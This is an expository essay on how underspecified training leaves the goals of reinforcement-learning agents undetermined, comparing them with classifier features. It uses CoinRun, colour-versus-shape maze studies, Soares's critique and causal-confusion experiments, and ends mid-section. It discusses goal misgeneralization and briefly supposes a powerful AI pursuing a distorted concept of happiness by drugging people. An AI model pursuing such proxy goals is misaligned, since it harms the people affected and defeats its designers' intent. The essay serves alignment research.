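# How underspecified goals in trained agents differ from underspecified features in classifiers

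## What does it mean for a classifier's features or an agent's goal to be underspecified?

Machine learning adjusts a mathematical model until it scores well on training data. Often many different models would score equally well on such data but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return any of these models. They first described this problem in predictors, which are trained models that map an input to an output, such as image classifiers. They have since applied the same reasoning to agents, which choose actions in an environment over time, and concluded, more worryingly, that rewarding an agent for the right thing does not determine what the trained agent will pursue. Unlike classifiers, agents gather much of their own training data, learn from scores rather than correct answers, and act over long sequences of steps, and any of these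 differences might affect that conclusion.

### Predictors and their features

In supervised learning, developers train a predictor on inputs paired with the correct outputs, called labels. For example, each photograph might be paired with the name of the thing it shows. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce its average error on these examples. Developers then test it on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training.

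A good held-out score doesn't show which features a classifier uses. A feature is a property of the input that a model's output depends on, such as colour, shape or position. Birds mostly appear in photographs of nature and cars in photographs of cities, so a classifier can often get the label right from either the object or the background, as Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Separating the two requires a picture such as a bird in a street scene. If the training set has no such pictures, which one the classifier uses depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Shape is not always the right feature to favour, and Teney and colleagues note that it would be sensible to prioritise colour for traffic signs.

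The usual reference on underspecification is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It defines a training pipeline as underspecified if the pipeline could return many predictors with similar, near-optimal risk. A predictor's risk is its expected error on data from the training distribution. Underspecification does harm when those predictors behave differently on other distributions, because the pipeline may then return a bad one even though a good one with similar risk was available.

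Their simplest illustration uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. Growth is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.6 and D = 2 and when β = 0.15 and D = 20, so the early curves coincide. But the model predicts that infections will peak at about 1.5% of the population with the short infectious period and about 30% with the long one. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happens to start.

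D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real image classifier. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common design, on photographs from ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets arbitrary details of training, such as the initial weights. On held-out photographs they scored nearly the same, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. When the team heavily pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on clean photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones, so a developer could not have found the better copies by ordinary validation.

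The evidence of underspecification is the spread among the fifty copies, since they all share the fall in the average. That spread varies a good deal with the test. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points under altered brightness and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that puts familiar objects in unusual settings. ImageNet training apparently determines some aspects of a ResNet-50 fairly well and leaves others largely undetermined.

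D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong feature. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the diagnosis that the skin alone might not, so a classifier that ignored it could well have scored worse in training. When a problem is underspecified, the desired predictor ties for the best score, but training may still produce a different predictor.

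Newer systems show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. The runs' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings from the training source, but spread over 8.57 points on a separate dataset, Common Voice, where the run that had been most accurate on the training source was the least accurate. A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's effect on the gaps between speaker groups but did not eliminate it.

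Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language-model-style networks on synthetic geometry problems. Their final training losses fell within a 5% band, but after further training on a new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of places ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 networks, 216 landed in the bottom group and only 15 reached 0.30. So a training procedure can leave an outcome underspecified and still produce similar results most of the time.

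### Agents and their rewards

Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled examples with interaction. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a score for that step. The rule by which it chooses actions given what it observes is its policy. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), often with a discount on later rewards:

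G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the end of a 15-step route adds 0.86 to the return. The horizon is the number of steps over which an agent acts, or over which its rewards count.

Nobody tells the agent what the right action would have been. Sutton, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, describes reinforcement learning as trial and error "with only delayed evaluative feedback". An agent may reach a coin at the end of a level partly because of a jump it made two hundred steps earlier, even if its movements in between didn't help. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions a later reward should make more or less likely.

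Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy using the advantage, which *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as the expected return after taking a given action in a given state, minus the policy's expected return from that state. If the policy's expected return from a ledge is 6 and its expected return after jumping is 8, jumping has an advantage of 2, and training makes the policy more likely to jump there.

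Classifiers and agents also get their training data differently. A collection of photographs exists before the classifier does and stays the same whatever the classifier guesses, whereas many agents learn from on-policy data, which the policy being trained produces. An agent that never turns left therefore collects no experience of what lies on the left. Exploration means trying actions that the current policy does not favour, and so reaching states that the agent would otherwise tend to miss.

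### A capable agent with the wrong goal

The standard example of an underspecified goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The agent became good at getting to the end. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ran past it and continued competently to the end of the level.

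"Get the coin" was the intended goal, the one the designers wanted. "Go right" was a proxy goal: it calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and the basic experiment contained none during training. (Langosco and colleagues also ran versions with some randomly placed coins, and found that the policy and the network that estimates its returns go wrong in different ways.)

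"Goal" here means the objective that best describes what a policy competently pursues, including in new situations. It need not resemble a wish or correspond to a distinct part of the network. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that fell into the first pit after the coin had moved would have shown a more ordinary failure of capability.

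Langosco and colleagues make this more precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what the agent did. The first is that it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, and the second is that it came from a device, a rule that maps observations to actions without any aim. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its trajectories are more probable on average under the agent explanation and it earns low reward in the new environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this definition semi-formal because it leaves how low the reward must be to judgement.

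The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues, whose *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system. Under this definition, the model's behaviour in the new setting must fit some goal other than the intended one, and the model must also be capable of the intended task there. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if a little extra tuning would be enough to make it do the task well. Without the capability condition, an agent that simply could not reach a coin in mid-level would count as having the wrong goal.

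The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so its failure was not a fault in the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies an imperfect stand-in for what they want. An agent with a misspecified goal can score highly on its reward while behaving badly, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward as soon as the coin is moved.

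The agents' goal was underspecified by the same definition as the fifty image classifiers, because a coin-seeking policy would have earned just as much in training, so the intended solution tied for best. D'Amour and colleagues found ambiguity by looking for variation between seeds, whereas Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. The training levels didn't determine the goal, and the inductive bias led to the same one each time. Variation between seeds is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but consistency doesn't show that the data determined the solution.

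Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a goal can remain underspecified even when a few training levels distinguish it from a proxy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy can do as well as possible on the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best achievable. A training procedure that gets only within 0.01 of the best may therefore produce it. Now suppose that 90% of levels after training are distinguishing, and that pursuing the proxy in each of them can lose more than half of the maximum return. The theorem guarantees that some policy is within 0.01 of the best achievable average return in training but more than 0.45 below the best achievable afterward. It doesn't establish how likely training is to find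 such a policy, which depends on inductive bias.

### From features to goals

Shah and colleagues build their account on the ordinary framework for learned functions, in which a classifier's outputs are labels and an agent's outputs are actions. Langosco and colleagues cite D'Amour's underspecification directly when they explain CoinRun. Spelled out, the inference from classifiers to agents goes like this:

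1. Many solutions fit. For a typical training task, many functions score about equally well and differ on inputs unlike those in training.
2. Inductive bias picks one. The scores are tied, so the leanings of the training procedure decide the outcome, with some help from chance.
3. Policies are solutions too. A policy is a function from observations to actions, and training selects it by its score.
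4. So the training reward does not fix the goal of a trained agent.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they don't establish the fourth. They show only that the training reward does not determine the agent's *behaviour* in new situations. The argument needs further premises to get from behaviour to goals, and from goals to a worry as large as the one about classifiers.

One premise is that agents have goals at all, meaning that some objective describes what they do in new situations better than a list of habits would. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view of a simulated world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Training had left that agent's behaviour underspecified too, but the result was not a wrong goal. Whether the premise holds depends more on what a goal is and how anyone could detect one than on any of the three differences between agents and classifiers.

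The argument also assumes that an agent's training data don't settle which goal it learns. This holds in basic CoinRun because the designers put the coin in the same place every time. Langosco and colleagues think suitable proxies are common in complex environments, and they may well be right, but a proxy remains a candidate only if training rarely exposes the difference between it and the intended goal. Because an agent gathers its own data, its behavior could make the assumption less or more likely to hold. It may run into situations that reveal the difference, even if no designer planned them, or its habits may keep it away from them.

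It is also questionable to assume that reward selects among goals the way labels select among features. A label specifies the correct output for one input, whereas a reward arrives after a series of actions and makes some of them more likely. The training procedure never compares "get the coin" with "go right" as candidate goals.

Finally, we can use the classifier results to judge how much to worry about agents only if the resulting errors are comparable. The conclusion in step 4 doesn't depend on this premise, but the lesson people draw from it does. When a classifier mislabels a photograph, the error doesn't affect the next photograph. An agent's action, however, changes the state from which it acts next, and Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". Long horizons make the premise harder to defend, since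 an error in the goal may grow over many steps, or may be noticed and corrected along the way.

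## Do agents have goals in the way classifiers have features?

It is fairly easy to check whether a classifier uses a feature such as colour, by changing only the colour of the object in a photograph and seeing whether the label changes. A goal is harder to pin down, partly because researchers use the word for several different things. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin to the end of the level. Saying that its goal was to go right may just summarise what it did. It may also mean that something inside the network represents an outcome and the agent plans to bring that outcome about. Or it may mean that the agent has a set of learned tendencies, such as moving right and jumping at gaps, that together look like the pursuit of one thing. Training could leave the goal underspecified in any of these senses, but evidence for one isn't always evidence for the others.

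### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Langosco and colleagues use the word in the descriptive sense, and their comparison of agents with devices turns it into a calculation. It gives a trajectory τ a probability under each explanation:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and η(R) is the prior weight on R, before observing the agent. The lower line is the equivalent expression for devices, which are rules without an aim. The same quantities also give the probability of each candidate R given the trajectory.

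Langosco and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a 20-by-20 board on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Every accessible square was a candidate goal with equal weight. They assumed an agent takes the best step towards its goal except when it moves at random, and averaged over all possible rates of random movement. Their devices were much simpler and responded only to the kind of square ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). Each device had one usual action for each kind of square but sometimes took a different one.

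A rough calculation shows why direct paths favour the agent explanation. Suppose a path reaches some square in 20 steps, with only one best step at each point, and the path follows that step every time. An agent heading for that square would take this path with a probability of about 0.06. If any of 400 squares is equally likely to be the goal, the probability is still about 0.00016, compared with about one in a trillion for random movement. A device can do better than random movement, but on open ground it always has an empty square ahead, so it favours the same action every time and each turn in the path counts as an error.

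The team compared four kinds of path. In the two middle columns below, a smaller number means a more probable path.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, but the route leads to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless they happen to meet a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
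| Goal moved, and the route leads to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The route to the old position is about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, so the formula treats the misgeneralizing policy as no less goal-directed than the successful one. The incapable policy comes out as probably a device. (The published logs, which look rounded, give about 0.05 for it and not 0.0674.)

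This supports the premise less strongly than one would expect from the 0.9999s. Langosco and colleagues scripted the paths themselves, so the formula recovered a difference they had built in, and they didn't run the calculation on the CoinRun agent. They acknowledge that sensible weights over goals are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. The result also depends on which devices are considered. Devices do poorly in the gridworld partly because they receive so little input. "Hold right, and jump when something is in the way" is also a device, and it might account for much of what the CoinRun agent does.

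Even so, Langosco and colleagues think incapability is easier to tell from a wrong goal in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. The two are hard to distinguish in a classifier. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and it is debatable whether such a mistake is a malfunction or the competent use of patterns that people don't notice. A reinforcement learning problem, by contrast, separates the dynamics, which determine what each action leads to, from the reward function, which scores the results. Capability roughly corresponds to understanding the dynamics, and the goal to understanding the reward.

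That is true of the problem, but a network trained on it needn't keep the parts separate. The CoinRun policy is built on a general-purpose image network, and its design doesn't require knowledge of pits to be stored separately from a preference for coins.

### Goals inside the network

Some agents do have separate parts. PlaNet, an example from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), learns one model to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. Before acting, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines its plan towards those with the highest predicted reward. Ngo and colleagues define a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes. PlaNet meets this definition if its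 reward model has learned robust representations of such outcomes, though they note that nobody is sure what it has learned.

For an agent built like this, the reasoning about classifiers extends easily to goals. Its reward model predicts expected rewards from states, so data that don't distinguish a coin from a wall will leave it underspecified, just as they would a classifier. The consequences are different, though. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better dynamics model should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward model is wrong, a better dynamics model may also make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

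The CoinRun agent is model-free, meaning that it chooses actions from observations without an explicit model of their effects. Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how far such agents plan towards represented goals. They cite signs that the ingredients for this kind of planning can appear without anyone designing them. Navigation agents have developed internal representations that help them plan routes, even in unfamiliar places, and a car-racing agent learned to predict the results of its actions as a by-product of learning to drive. Ngo and colleagues don't take a firm stance on existing networks, but they predict that represented goals will become much more common, because planning is an efficient way to use limited data. This forecast may well be right, but there is little evidence for represented goals in the agents that have shown goal misgeneralization.

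Limited evidence from CoinRun suggests that one system can contain more than one candidate for "the goal". The training method uses a critic, a network that estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and that the coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was still highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the agent kept moving right all 114 times it got there. A researcher who took the critic's values for the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

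Langosco himself also questioned whether a learned goal is the same kind of thing as a reward function, in a reply to *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. A reward function assigns numbers to the states and actions of the training environment. An agent whose model of the world extends beyond that environment could have a goal about things those states don't include, and no reward function defined on them could express it. He added that extending a reward function beyond the training situations is itself questionable, but he knew of no less flawed definition. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* goes further, claiming that a learned optimizer's objective always differs in type from the objective used to train it.

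A classifier that uses the background and one that uses the bird are two functions of the same photograph, so it is clear what the training data failed to decide between. If Langosco's doubt is right, it is less clear what training left open for an agent, because a list of candidate goals described in terms of the training environment would omit some of the things the agent could end up pursuing.

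Soares's own complaint was that the word "misgeneralization" covered two different failures. An AI whose behaviour in training reliably pleases people may have acquired a single concept of human happiness that departs from ours in extreme cases, so that once it is powerful enough it keeps everyone drugged. Or it may never have had such a concept. Soares suggests that its pleasing behaviour could have come from several unrelated drives, such as drives towards energy and memory, which happened to balance in training and stop balancing when the AI becomes more capable. Getting an AI to pursue one concept at all is a different task from getting that concept right in extreme cases, and he thought Ngo and colleagues had conflated the two. A later version of their paper does allow for policies that learn several goals, some good and some bad, which interact in complicated ways in new situations.

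Some commenters on the post disputed the distinction. One argued that it was only a matter of degree, since the AI has the wrong goal either way and there is no exact line between one clean goal and a thousand small ones. Another defended the term by defining the goal that misgeneralizes in terms of behaviour, as whatever goal an observer can use to model the system accurately. The same could be said of a husky classifier that has learned to detect snow.

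The objection about degree seems right, but the distinction still changes what underspecification means. If an agent has one concept, a developer can hope to find a situation that distinguishes it from the alternatives and rules out the wrong one. If the agent has a mixture of drives, there may be no answer to which goal training selected, because training set the strength of each drive. This is closer to the situation with classifiers, which can weigh the object, background and texture together.

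### The yellow gem and the red line

Several experiments test whether an agent's goal can be ambiguous in the way a classifier's features can. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line's position was random, so the agent couldn't succeed by learning a location. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem, 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. It had apparently learned to pursue a colour, which is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted it to pursue lines.

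In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to study this misgeneralization more closely. They found that the software shrinks the agent's view of the maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which made line objects invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. So they built a simpler maze in which both objects were properly visible. Training in it took about 40 minutes instead of about 40 hours, which made it practical to train a hundred agents that differed only in their random seed.

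Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line while others stuck with the gem. The difference seems to come from how computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect the yellow gem but not the green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both and may well prefer the line because its shape is familiar.

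Against a plain black background, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green line, though many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, but this correlation (R² = 0.56) was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.

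These results are the closest match to the classifier experiments. Agents whose training differed only in the seed remained capable but pursued different things in a new situation, because training had left a visual feature unspecified. The results also show how easily an observer can misname a goal. "It wants yellow things" fitted the original behaviour well, but for many agents "it approaches whatever is bright in the green channel" would have predicted more. Langosco and colleagues saw the same preference across several seeds, but their test was a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, on which most agents happened to agree.

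### A ranking of unfamiliar objects

A consistent choice between two objects could be an isolated habit, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another across many objects. They trained 298 agents in randomly generated mazes, each to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, with a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Most agents then had a second stage of training on a red or black object. Some also encountered a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

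Afterwards Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects. The 24 objects they used, including a colour and two shapes that had never marked a goal, gave 276 possible pairs. For each pair they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They then tried to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object. On this model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

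P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a demanding requirement. If an agent chooses A over B 88% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, the scores are about 2 apart in each case, so the agent must choose A over C about 98% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions named the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. (They left out near-ties, where the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.)

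The reward didn't require these choices to be consistent, so their consistency is good evidence that agents can have goals in the descriptive sense. It isn't evidence of planning, because a network that heads for whichever object activates its visual filters more strongly would also produce a consistent ranking. The agents also typically didn't pursue most of the objects, so much of each ranking covers objects that barely attracted them.

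Brown and Young's results also bear on Soares's distinction. They report how well the choices fit a simple sum, in which an object's score is a value for its colour plus a value for its shape. On their measure, uniform guessing has an error of 0.368, separate scores for all 24 objects reduce it to 0.092, and the sum reduces it to 0.125. The sum therefore achieves about 88% of the improvement that separate scores do. In this maze at least, an agent trained to reach a red cross seems to end up with a mixture of an attraction to red and an attraction to crosses, and much less of a single concept of a red cross.

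### Goals that outlast their training

The two-stage agents show how such mixtures build up. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Brown and Young found this persistence across their two-stage agents. They also found that a feature shared by both stages interferes with learning new ones. When an agent had first learned to reach a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

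Their explanation is a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers w, and computes the value of an object with features φ as

v = φ · Sw

The matrix S sets how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over into another. The probability that the agent reaches the object is e^v / (1 + e^v). Training on an object raises its value until it arrives at a fixed target v*, and changes w only as far as necessary:

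new w = old w + [(v* − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

A simple case shows how this produces both effects. All features are learned at the same rate with no spillover, all values start at 0, and the target is 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamonds a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 1 more, split equally between red and crosses. The agent ends with red at 1.5, diamonds at 1 and crosses at 0.5. Had it trained on the red cross alone, crosses would have reached 1. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the two stages would swap the values of crosses and diamonds. Brown and Young did find strong effects of order when the goals shared a feature, but not when they shared none.

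Using the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model identified the preferred object 87.71% of the time when reaching neither object counted as a possible outcome, and 79.03% of the time when that outcome was excluded. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents fairly well. Ignoring everything except the last stage raised the prediction error from 0.151 to 0.204, whereas ignoring the order of the stages raised it only to 0.153. Training history therefore affects what these agents pursue, but the order of the stages accounts for little of the variation overall.

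These results support the worry about goals, because a correct reward in the last stage of training doesn't remove attractions that an agent acquired earlier. They also partly ease it, because the goals that training left open varied only within limits, and a few numbers predicted most of them. Neither effect is necessarily specific to agents. Brown and Young connect the blocking to gradient starvation, the tendency of neural networks to neglect other useful features once an easily learned one dominates.

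### Why shape in one maze and colour in another?

Brown and Young's agents followed shape more than colour on average, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents followed colour. Brown and Young attribute their result to convolutional networks, a standard image-processing design that earlier research had found to classify by shape. But Langosco and colleagues used convolutional networks too, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

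Visibility probably explains part of the difference. In the original gem test, the red line was often out of the agent's view, which would favour the gem whatever the agent had learned. But visibility can't explain all of it, because the preference for the gem persisted in the simplified maze, where both objects were visible. The colour channels seem to explain most of the preference there.

The particular colours and shapes also matter. Brown and Young fitted strengths of 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for pluses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. Shapes are stronger on average, but red and blue are both stronger than diamonds. Accordingly, their agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red. A study using only diamonds might have reported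 a preference for colour. Neither group varied these differences one at a time. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single seed, so we can't tell from their results whether a second agent with the same training would have ranked the objects the same way.

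## Can exploration or varied training environments show an agent which goal is meant?

An agent that gathers its own data may be able to separate two things that have always occurred together, and the reward it then receives will support one explanation over the other. This is the best reason to expect goals to be less ambiguous than features. It applies only when the agent's own actions can resolve the ambiguity, which they could not in CoinRun.

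### Acting as a kind of experiment

People who visit a doctor are ill more often than people who don't, but avoiding the doctor doesn't make anyone healthier. Causal theory therefore distinguishes P(illness | visit), the probability of illness among people who happen to visit, from P(illness | do(visit)), the probability if someone made people go. Choosing an action requires the second probability, but recorded data generally reveal only the first.

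Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own experience automatically learns the probability of a result if it takes an action, rather than the probability of that result among cases where the action was observed. The two probabilities differ only when something unobserved influences both the action and its result. Their example is an athlete whose health affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores. Suppose she is injured half the time. When healthy, she shoots at 80% of her chances and scores from half of those shots. When injured, she shoots at 20% and scores from a tenth. A coach who can't see injuries will find that 42% of her shots go in, but if he told her to shoot at every chance, only 30% would. The athlete knows when she is injured, so she learns separate rates, 50% when healthy and 10% when injured,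 which correctly predict how often she will score if she shoots.

In general, if the agent's observations S include everything that influences both its choice of action A and the reward R, then

P(R | do(A = a), S) = P(R | A = a, S)

Random exploration doesn't change this, because the random choice doesn't separately affect the reward. An agent that learns from someone else's records is in the coach's position unless it can observe everything they observed. That is possible in Go, where the whole board is visible, but not in most real situations.

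The clearest experimental support comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to drive from images that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but from the recordings alone it looks like a cause, because the network can predict most of the braking from it. The network may therefore learn to brake only when the light is on, and then it won't brake for a pedestrian.

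This is ordinary supervised learning, and it has the same ambiguity as a classifier that can use either the bird or the background. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this ambiguity in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to what the network observed. Two were the control problems MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot. The others were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small digit on the screen showed the previous action. Networks with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations than networks without it or never performed as well. In Pong, the digit improved predictions of the expert's held-out actions but made the network play worse.

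They point to the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989; lower is better). But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

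Statistical analysis of the recordings didn't help either. A standard test for whether a variable causes the expert's action checks whether it carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the misleading cue carried 0.027. The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the car's current position, so the position adds no information even though it causes the expert's next action.

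### Letting the reward choose between cues

De Haan and colleagues addressed the problem by letting the imitator act. They first trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the observed variables, hiding a random subset during training and indicating to the network which variables remained. They could then get a different policy by choosing a different subset, and each subset was in effect a hypothesis about what the expert had been responding to.

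They then ran these policies in the environment, recorded the returns, and gradually favoured the subsets that did well. Hopper has 14 variables and so 16,384 subsets, too many to try separately. The method therefore assumes that each variable raises or lowers the return by its own fixed amount, which leaves 14 amounts and a constant to estimate. In a second version, the researchers picked the states where the candidate policies disagreed most and asked the expert what to do there.

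Using returns, the method needed only tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper to find the right variables and come close to the performance of networks that had never received the misleading cue. On the Atari games, where a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, the method matched an unconfused imitator on Pong and UpNDown and improved substantially on Enduro. Expert queries also helped on MountainCar and Hopper, and required far fewer answers than DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the imitator has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games, apparently because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well the imitator plays.

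The experiments also needed variables that separate the true causes from the misleading cue. When the team replaced MountainCar's three variables with mixtures of all three, the return after 30 episodes fell from −137 to −145, and the return with 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

One comparison suggests that interaction may be enough without explicitly testing hypotheses. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an imitator to act in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's. On Hopper, the extra cue made no significant difference to GAIL's training, but GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match what the targeted method achieved in tens of episodes.

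These results do show that an agent can use interaction to resolve an ambiguity about features, at least in simple tasks. The brake light comes on only after the imitator brakes, so relying on the light leads to failures, which lower its return. In the version that used returns, however, the environment already included a score that distinguished good driving from bad. The experiments tested which cue should guide an action, while the standard of success stayed fixed.

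### Too little exploration

An agent can also fail to perform the informative experiment. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that agents trained by direct interaction still learned spurious correlations when they explored too little. This happened even with algorithms that have PAC-MDP guarantees, which roughly means that, with high probability, the agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

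An exploration algorithm can be guaranteed to reach a near-maximum return and still leave the agent confused about what produces the reward. Suppose pressing a lever produces food, and a lamp happens to be lit whenever the agent presses it. An agent that presses the lever only in lamplight may already collect as much food as possible. To learn that the lamp is irrelevant, it would have to switch the lamp off and press again, which brings in no extra food. An algorithm that explores only until its return is near the maximum may never do this, and the agent's own habits may even keep the lamp lit.

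Lyle and colleagues therefore designed an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment. They report that it avoided confusion better than existing methods across a range of tasks. This narrows Schulte and Poupart's argument, because their equation guarantees that what an agent learns about an action in a given state is causal, but the agent still has to try that action in that state.

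### What a controller learns from the states it visits

Neural networks make it hard to say exactly how much exploration buys, because nobody can list all the solutions that training might have produced. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed a problem simple enough to allow this. The state is a list of D numbers, x, and the controller has to bring all of them to zero. The system moves according to

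next x = Ax + Bu, where u = Kx

Here A describes how the state changes without control, and B describes how the control u affects it. Training adjusts the controller K to minimise the squared length of the state, summed over H steps.

Control isn't penalized and can push the state in any direction, so the best controller brings the state to zero in one step, meaning (A + BK)x = 0 for every starting state x used in training. If those starting states don't span all D dimensions, infinitely many controllers satisfy this condition. They act identically from the training starts but can differ arbitrarily from states outside their span, much like D'Amour and colleagues' equally accurate classifiers.

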